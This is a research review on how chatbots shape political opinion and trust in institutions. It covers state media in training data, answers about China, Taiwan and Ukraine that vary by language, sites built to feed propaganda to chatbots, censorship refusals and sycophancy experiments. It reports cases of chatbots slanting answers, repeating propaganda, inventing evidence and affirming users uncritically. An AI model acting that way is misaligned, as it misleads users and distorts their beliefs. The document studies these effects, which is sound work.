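A chatbot might also weaken institutions without saying anything against them. Someone who asks it about a rash, a new law or a war no longer needs to visit the website of the health service, the government or a newspaper. If the answers are quick, polite and usually right, that person may come to rely on the chatbot and stop thinking of turning to those institutions. Auditing the chatbot's answers wouldn't reveal this effect, because every answer could be accurate and fair.

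Some survey evidence seems to support this. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports on a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, in which "thirty percent more people" trusted their chatbot than their elected representative. Nearly 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The first figure is ambiguous, because if 40% trusted their representative, it could mean that either 52% or 70% trusted their chatbot. The survey had 1,052 participants from 68 countries, an average of about 15 per country, which is too few to learn much about any one country.

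By contrast, Euronews reported in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) that people do not trust AI much and trust the companies behind it even less. Both can be true, because people may distrust AI as a force in society and still trust the particular chatbot that helped them with a tax form.

Neither kind of survey shows that trust has moved from institutions to chatbots. Politicians were unpopular long before chatbots existed, and people trust politicians and chatbots for different things, since a chatbot can't raise taxes or start a war. Trust in one may even support trust in the other. People who trust their government might be more willing to use a chatbot it approves of, and a chatbot that cites the health service may leave users' opinion of the service unchanged or improve it. In that case the institution would lose visitors but not trust, though losing visitors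 would still be a serious problem for a newspaper that depends on subscriptions.

Some experimental evidence shows that conversations build trust in AI. In their first experiment on uncertain believers, Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those who had heard arguments against one. The difference between the groups is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which came to trust AI more when all four experiments are combined. But users did not lose trust in the chatbot even when it invented evidence.

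To find out whether institutions lose trust as a result, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot for weeks or months and track their trust in both the chatbot and institutions. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a trial in Benin, has a suitable design. From April to May 2026, researchers encouraged randomly chosen participants to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, paid for their access, and let them use it as much as they liked. The main outcomes include trust in the chatbot and knowledge of politics. Asking the same people how much they trust newspapers, courts and the government would directly test whether trust in the chatbot replaces trust in institutions.

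## What do chatbots say about wars and governments, and who shapes it?

Chatbots often describe the same government or war differently depending on the language of the question. On some subjects, answers differ even more between models from different countries. Some of these differences probably come from text that governments control. Others come from rules that governments and companies impose, as when someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions.

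Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers, or an LLM they use as a judge, check whether a chatbot's answers lean to one side. Because nobody else reads those answers, an audit can't show that they changed anyone's opinion. In the formula from the first section, an audit helps to estimate *s*, the share of people who get a slanted answer, but not how many people ask the question or how much the answer changes their opinion.

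Auditors also need something to compare the answers with. For a factual question, such as whether Russian troops killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, they can use the evidence. People don't agree on a neutral answer to how well a government rules, so many auditors instead compare two answers from the same model. If a model praises China's government in Chinese and criticises it in English, at least one of the answers is slanted, though the comparison can't show which.

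### How state media can reach a chatbot's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies testing whether governments affect chatbots by controlling the press. The researchers began with Chinese text that officials had clearly coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training LLMs.

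About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread elsewhere on the web. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that comparison counts copies of state text anywhere and only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

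Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the researchers in the second study looked for signs that those models had been trained on the same material. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

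The third study was an experiment in which researchers took Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a similar but smaller effect. After training each copy on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China was an autocracy. The copy trained on general web text said it was, while the copy trained on scripted news said China was a democratic country.

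In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When LLMs judged the answers about China, GPT-4o picked the one originally in Chinese 84.0% of the time and Claude Opus 88.2%. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always very slightly more favourable would score 100%.

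The researchers had written those questions themselves, so for the fifth study they used 822 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The pattern was the same. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were for information or opinions. Slanted text could therefore also reach people who read what users write with a chatbot's help.

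The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In those with the most press freedom, the local answers differed little from the English ones or were slightly more critical.

### Which of these steps show cause and effect?

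The extra-training experiment provides the clearest causal evidence, because the researchers controlled what the model was trained on. It shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect in commercial training. The model was trained on the new articles last, when they have the most influence, and its earlier training included little other Chinese text that might dilute their effect.

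The comparisons between Chinese and English are causal in a narrower sense. Only the language of the question changed, so the language must have caused the difference in the answers. But the comparisons don't show why language has this effect. One possible explanation is that people writing in Chinese may be warmer about China than people writing in English, even where no official has told them what to write. The searches for matching text and memorised phrases only establish that state-coordinated material was present, or probably present, in training data. The comparison of 37 countries is correlational, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

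Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations but argue that state influence best explains all six together. They also repeated three of the studies on newer models, and UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that the results held. In it, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says the team found no evidence that AI companies tried to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind.

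The amount of state media in training data varies greatly between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured it in another large open collection of web pages, counting independent public broadcasters as state media. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share was much higher in some languages with little text online, at 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent public broadcasters stopped letting AI developers and others collect their pages.

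For Chinese it was 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, which misses copies on other sites.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared answers about the war in Ukraine across far more languages. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pairs of statements, each made up of a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion, and the pro-Ukrainian statement blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 ratings.

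Chupilkin then calculated a balance score for each language by subtracting the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score can range from −100 to 100, and a negative score means the models agreed more with the pro-Ukrainian statements.

The balance was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian. As an invented example, suppose that average agreement with the pro-Russian statements was 15 out of 100 in Ukrainian and 25 in Russian. Average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements would then have to be 85.49 and 69.97:

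$$15 - 85.49 = -70.49 \qquad\qquad 25 - 69.97 = -44.97$$

The gap between the two languages is 25.52 points on a 200-point scale, or about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference is considerable, but someone asking in Russian would still get answers clearly on Ukraine's side.

The models leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages. The weakest lean was −27.31, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The answers in Russian were not unusual: the average score across countries was −47.92, and answers in Mandarin, at −42.72, leaned slightly less towards Ukraine than those in Russian. Answers in Ukrainian were the outlier, and their especially strong lean towards Ukraine explains most of the gap between the two languages. The gap is therefore little evidence that Russian propaganda dominates the answers in Russian.

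A lean towards Ukraine is also not necessarily a mistake, because Chupilkin's labels show which side a statement favours, regardless of whether it is true. One of the pro-Ukrainian statements, for example, bases Ukraine's claim to Crimea on the country's internationally recognised borders, a position with strong support in international law.

Chupilkin also gave each country a score based on its official languages, and compared the scores with public opinion and government policy.

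| Compared with | Countries | Correlation with a more Russia-leaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable views of Russia in a 2024 survey | 35 | 0.57 |
| Not supporting Ukraine in six United Nations votes | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.71 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation between countries that the scores can account for, which is about a third for views of Russia, a seventh for the votes and half for aid.

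These correlations don't show that chatbots influenced anyone, because the survey and the votes took place before these models existed. The models may have learned from text that reflects each country's politics, which could happen without propaganda. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as one possible cause but did not trace any claims through training data. The study also had no human readers, so it can't show whether a 25-point difference in a model's ratings would change a reader's opinion.

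### Could poor translation explain the pattern?

Chupilkin translated the statements and checked the translations automatically, and no independent speakers confirmed that the statements meant the same thing in every language. This matters most for small languages, which LLMs handle less well. A model that fails to interpret a statement may rate it near the middle of the scale, which pulls the balance towards zero. If a model with a true balance of −50 rated half the statements at 50 out of 100 for this reason, its measured balance would be about −25. It would then appear to lean more towards Russia in that language than in others, even if it hadn't been trained on any Russian propaganda.

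This could also affect the comparison with the UN votes. Many of the languages with little text online are official languages in Africa and Asia, where governments were more likely to abstain on Ukraine. It is less likely to explain the results for aid, because most of the 41 donors are richer countries with plenty of text online. The broad pattern remained when Chupilkin removed any one of the ten pairs of statements, so a single bad translation can't explain it. But if the models read a whole language poorly, all ten pairs would be affected. Fluent speakers could test this by checking the translations and asking the models to explain what each statement means.

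### Chinese and American models on Taiwan and the United States

The studies so far mostly compare languages within the same model. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with an American one, OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers, most of them at Taiwan AI Labs, turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or places. They asked these in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). GPT-4o then flagged any answer with signs of Chinese state propaganda or negative framing of the United States.

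| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek | Propaganda, OpenAI | Anti-American, DeepSeek | Anti-American, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

The amount of propaganda depended more on the language than on the model. The American model's propaganda rate in Simplified Chinese was twice the Chinese model's rate in Traditional Chinese, which fits the idea that models pick up official positions from their training text. Only DeepSeek produced anti-American answers, most often on questions about domestic politics and elections, where the rate was 24% in Simplified Chinese. An OpenAI model judged the answers from both OpenAI's product and a competitor's, which could have favoured OpenAI, although a human annotator agreed with at least 93% of its judgements in small samples.

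In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country, in both English and Traditional Chinese. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided phrases that the Chinese government uses. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, while DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all of them. Another DeepSeek model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have trained this model to promote Beijing's position to foreigners.

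Ten questions are too few to support that suggestion. A difference this large would arise by chance 4.6% of the time under Ko's statistical test, but 12.5% of the time under the exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers. Two other Chinese models did worse in English, but by only one question each. Ko's abstract reports language differences in 15 of the 17 models, but the detailed results show them in 12. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers personally, with a second reviewer for unclear cases. The questions measure how closely a model's answers match Taiwan's view of its own status, which Beijing rejects and many governments avoid endorsing.

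In English, DeepSeek's slant therefore almost disappeared on Huang and colleagues' general questions but was strong on Ko's. Perhaps its developers trained it to repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan in every language, while its vaguer attitudes came from Chinese training text and appeared mainly in Chinese. Waight and colleagues also found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in both Chinese and English. But a model's country of origin affects its training text, supported languages and rules, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* warns that outsiders can't easily separate these effects.

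### False claims about the war in Ukraine

Other auditors have asked chatbots about specific false claims. In January 2026, the Ukrainian project Policy Genome published a test of six chatbots using seven questions about Russian propaganda, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were generally accurate in every language. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, mostly repeated Kremlin claims in Russian and refused to answer in English. In one case it displayed a correct English answer about Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal.

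DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven answers in Russian (29%) and gave misleading facts in one (14%). With so few questions, one different answer could have changed either figure by about 14 percentage points.

The four American chatbots sometimes treated a Russian claim and the evidence against it as equally credible. When the researchers asked who had provoked the war, Grok's reply called the question "highly contentious" and dependent on one's perspective. Such an answer could make a reader less sure who invaded whom, even if nothing in it is false.

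Answers can also change from one occasion to the next. Ihor Samokhodskyi, who ran the Policy Genome test, wrote in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that chatbots present different versions of reality in different languages. He reports elsewhere that Alice told Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing. In July 2026, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) put nine questions to five chatbots. Alice first declined, in Russian, to name who had started the war, but when asked for an answer in English it replied "Russia". A chatbot's nationality doesn't always predict its answers. In the same test, a Ukrainian chatbot, Lapathoniia, said Russia had the military advantage, while the other four, including Alice, described a stalemate.

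In a larger test, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, reports that questions about NATO or peace talks produced such citations much more often than questions about refugees. It also reports that the language of the question made little difference, but all five languages were Western European, so this doesn't contradict the differences Chupilkin found. A chatbot may also cite a Russian outlet to show what Moscow claims, without endorsing it.

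### Websites written for chatbots

Governments and disinformation networks are increasingly trying to make chatbots repeat their propaganda, according to the Ukrainian media group Detector Media. One method is to fill the web with material that developers might collect for training or that chatbots might find when they search for an answer. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

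Evidence on whether the method works is mixed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition in a small audit that put 13 questions to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to Radina (2025). NewsGuard had asked about false claims that the network was already spreading, so its chatbots were more likely to repeat them than if the questions had covered a wider range of subjects.

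Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable material online. When a chatbot searches for an obscure rumour, it may find only pages that spread the rumour. The researchers conclude that these voids explain the references better than manipulation does, but the two can work together, because a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids, whether or not its owners meant to influence chatbots.

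Li and colleagues tested what happens once a chatbot finds such pages. They asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to, and gave them state media articles to use in their answers. Articles from one country's state media shifted the answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English. Articles from all the countries involved made the answers more consistent across languages, but the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. The models were fairly old, and the experiment supplied the articles directly, whereas in ordinary use a propagandist must first get a page into the search results.

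In July 2026, researchers were still finding that chatbots cited Russian outlets under European Union sanctions, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

### Government rules and companies' own tests

A government with power over developers can regulate chatbots' answers directly. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and the internet regulator checks how the models respond to sensitive questions.

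Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many on subjects that the government censors. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

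Training text alone probably doesn't explain these refusals. Switching a model's language from Chinese to English changed the refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain why it refused less.

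Even so, this is stronger evidence of deliberate control than anything the Pravda network has produced. A refusal can keep people from learning that there are positions other than the government's, even though it doesn't argue for the government's. Someone outside China can easily ask a different chatbot, but China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

The United States has taken a narrower approach. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but companies can still sell other models to the public.

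Some companies test their own models for political balance. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model paired requests from the left and right of American politics and uses an LLM to judge whether it handles both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A month earlier, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with politics, so it doesn't show how often a political answer is biased.

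Each company chose the questions and scoring method for its own test, so it could have favoured its own models, although Anthropic's test put Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly ahead of Claude. Both tests also focused on American politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans equally in English and still describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese, as earlier models from both companies did when Waight and colleagues tested them.

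## Do chatbots change views when nobody has told them to persuade?

Ordinary chatbots do change some of their users' views, though apparently by less than chatbots told to persuade. The direction of the change is less clear. If a chatbot's answers lean one way, as many did in the audits above, its users might move towards that position. If it tends to agree with whoever is typing, they might become surer of what they already thought. A poll's average would probably show only the first effect.

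### Discussing policy with six ordinary chatbots

In the DeliberationBench experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. The models' only instruction in the system prompt for policy discussions was not to reveal which model they were. Participants rated a set of policy proposals from 0 to 10. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, then discussed the subject of the proposals with a chatbot for about ten minutes, while the rest talked with one about travel.

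About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings on US political questions moved by an average of the equivalent of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average effect of the persuasive chatbots in Britain was also 9.4 points, but that figure measures net movement towards the chatbot's position, while the figure for ordinary chatbots counts changes in every direction, including random ones. Hewitt and colleagues describe the effects as modest compared with those of chatbots told to persuade.

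DeliberationBench compared the changes in participants' views with the results of deliberative polls to judge whether the changes were desirable. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers question a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they ask the original questions again. All 65 proposals in DeliberationBench came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and others covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

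Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This was true of both the political proposals and the proposals about chatbots, but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 well below the others on most measures of conversation quality.

In the polls on political questions, people's opinions became more alike, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 on the ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, however, opinions were slightly more spread out (the SD rose by 0.11), and the gap between the parties hardly changed. The average opinion can shift even as people grow further apart. But the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group, so the policy conversations may not have caused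 it.

### Is a deliberative poll a good standard?

People who disagree about taxes may still agree that balanced information and open discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind. So a deliberative poll lets researchers judge a chatbot's influence without first deciding which opinions are correct.

But a similar result doesn't show that the process was similar. If a chatbot invented a statistic that moved people in the same direction as the true one would have, DeliberationBench would score both answers equally well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may change minds quite differently from a discussion among citizens, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The polls may also be slanted, because someone has to choose the briefing materials. And a chatbot that moves people differently from a poll may have told them something important that the briefing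 left out.

A good match across many proposals could also hide a slant on a few. A company's chatbot might follow the polls on tax and voting but mislead people about AI regulation. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one and being especially suspicious of any that would benefit the chatbot's maker.

The standard would be hard to apply to wars, because the facts of a war can change in a week. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it. A large mismatch with a recent poll is a good reason to look closely at what a chatbot tells people, but a match is only weak evidence that its influence is legitimate.

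### A chatbot with no assigned view on feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on spoken conversations. In it, 616 British adults rated their view of feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and the rest recorded their own views without a chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot were told to hold a position, but none were told to persuade. The table shows the estimated shifts relative to the recording group, converted to a 0–100 scale. A minus sign means a shift towards "not far enough".

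| Chatbot's assigned position | Shift (points) | Conversations in which it offered new evidence | Conversations rated sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.7 | 73% | 98% |
| Not far enough | −9.6 | 98% | 87% |
| Too far | +3.8 | 88% | 87% |

The chatbot with no assigned position still moved people towards the feminist side. Those who started on the other side moved furthest, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot had simply reinforced people's opinions.

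The model also argued less well for the position that feminism has gone too far. It changed the subject more often, and when users disagreed with that position it responded to their stated reasons only about a quarter of the time. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that models argue best for positions they already lean towards. They also point out that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. The experiment tested only one model on one topic, so it can't separate these explanations.

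### Chatbots with a political leaning

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a much stronger slant. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. Participants first used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Most treated it like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the term meant.

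In most comparisons, people who used a liberal or conservative chatbot moved further towards its side than users of the neutral version did, even when they belonged to the other party. In the exceptions, people's views may have had little room to move. Republicans already supported the conservative subjects, so the conservative chatbot added little. On the liberal subjects, the neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version had no further effect.

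In a second task, participants divided a city's budget and discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal version gave 6.6% less to public safety and 5.0% more to education. The biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness.

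Just over half of the people who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI changed their views less in one of the comparisons. Both results are tentative, because the researchers could not assign awareness or knowledge at random and the groups were small. The biased versions had explicit partisan instructions, so they were probably more slanted than most commercial chatbots.

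### Writing with a biased assistant

People also use LLMs to help draft emails and essays, and may not expect the software to affect their opinions. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose autocomplete tool favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

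Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of testing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that those with the assistant ended up nearly half a step closer to its position on a five-step scale, or up to about 12 points out of 100. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

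The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, and again found that those opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or immediately afterwards, made no difference.

This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding, described earlier, that people who saw ChatGPT as politically biased were harder to persuade. One possible reason is that readers can dismiss an argument from a biased source, whereas writers who have used a biased phrase have already made the argument themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, but the experiments did not test this explanation or whether the effect lasts.

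AI writing assistance could also change how people see one another. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help made writers seem more politically extreme and less open to changing their minds. If many people write about politics with AI, readers may think the public is more divided than it is.

### How agreement could make people more certain

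*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Sycophancy is common in personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

Agreement can strengthen a belief if the user mistakes it for independent evidence. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), someone who suggests that films are getting longer is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is someone who suggests they are getting shorter. As an invented example, suppose a user is 60% sure that a foreign government is planning an invasion, and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time. If the chatbot agrees, the user's confidence should rise to

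$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86$$

Treating a second agreeing answer as new evidence would raise the user's confidence to 96%. But if the chatbot would also have agreed with the opposite suggestion, neither answer is evidence, and the user should still be 60% sure.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested sycophantic chatbots on four political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with these chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased. Of the two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

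Other experiments also suggest that the information a chatbot gives affects people's views more than flattery does. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* separately varied whether a chatbot gave information for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, and whether its tone was sycophantic. The slant of the information had a strong effect, and the tone had a smaller one. In the voice experiment, sycophancy was associated with feeling that the chatbot agreed and was persuasive, but not with any change of opinion. That comparison is weak because only about one conversation in eleven was not sycophantic. The margin of error was about 5 points either way on a scale from 0 to 100.

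A chatbot that agrees with people doesn't always make them more extreme than one that disagrees. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The groups did not differ detectably in how extreme their own positions were. People felt warmer towards the opposing party after talking with a supposed member who agreed with them, but this had faded a month later. Everyone discussed politics with the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether all the groups moved by the same amount.

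### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Katharina Reinecke, who worked with Fisher, asked what would happen if people talked with biased chatbots "for years" (Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). A chatbot that remembers its user could become more influential or more agreeable over time. In the British experiments, chatbots told to persuade were only slightly more persuasive when given personal details about the user, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that context from a user's earlier interactions often makes models more sycophantic.

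*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reported a five-day trial in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version started afresh every day, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information about themselves.

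The trial can't show how a personalised chatbot affects political opinions, because nobody discussed politics. The finding about repeated use is also less certain than the comparison between versions, because everyone used a chatbot for all five days. Some of the change over time may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

Longer trials, too, have mostly measured things other than changes in people's views. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled trials of three to twelve weeks that measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence on the chatbot.

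### When do views converge, and when do they harden?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares the two predictions most directly. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they either talked with an ordinary chatbot, talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no conversation. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

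The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the conversations to leave people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no conversation did.

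The explanation may be that even a biased set of arguments contains something the user hadn't considered. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Users may also have learned to expect agreement and give it less weight, as the user in the invasion example should have done. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. But knowing about the bias may not protect users enough. The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational user can grow increasingly certain of something false when talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

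These results fit those of Rathje and colleagues better than they first seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje's team found that standard models had no effect on their four highly polarised issues, and that attitudes shifted only with chatbots made more agreeable or more disagreeable. So hardening people's views seems to require more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots show, at least in a short conversation. But a developer could make a chatbot more sycophantic for all its users at once. Frantzi and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

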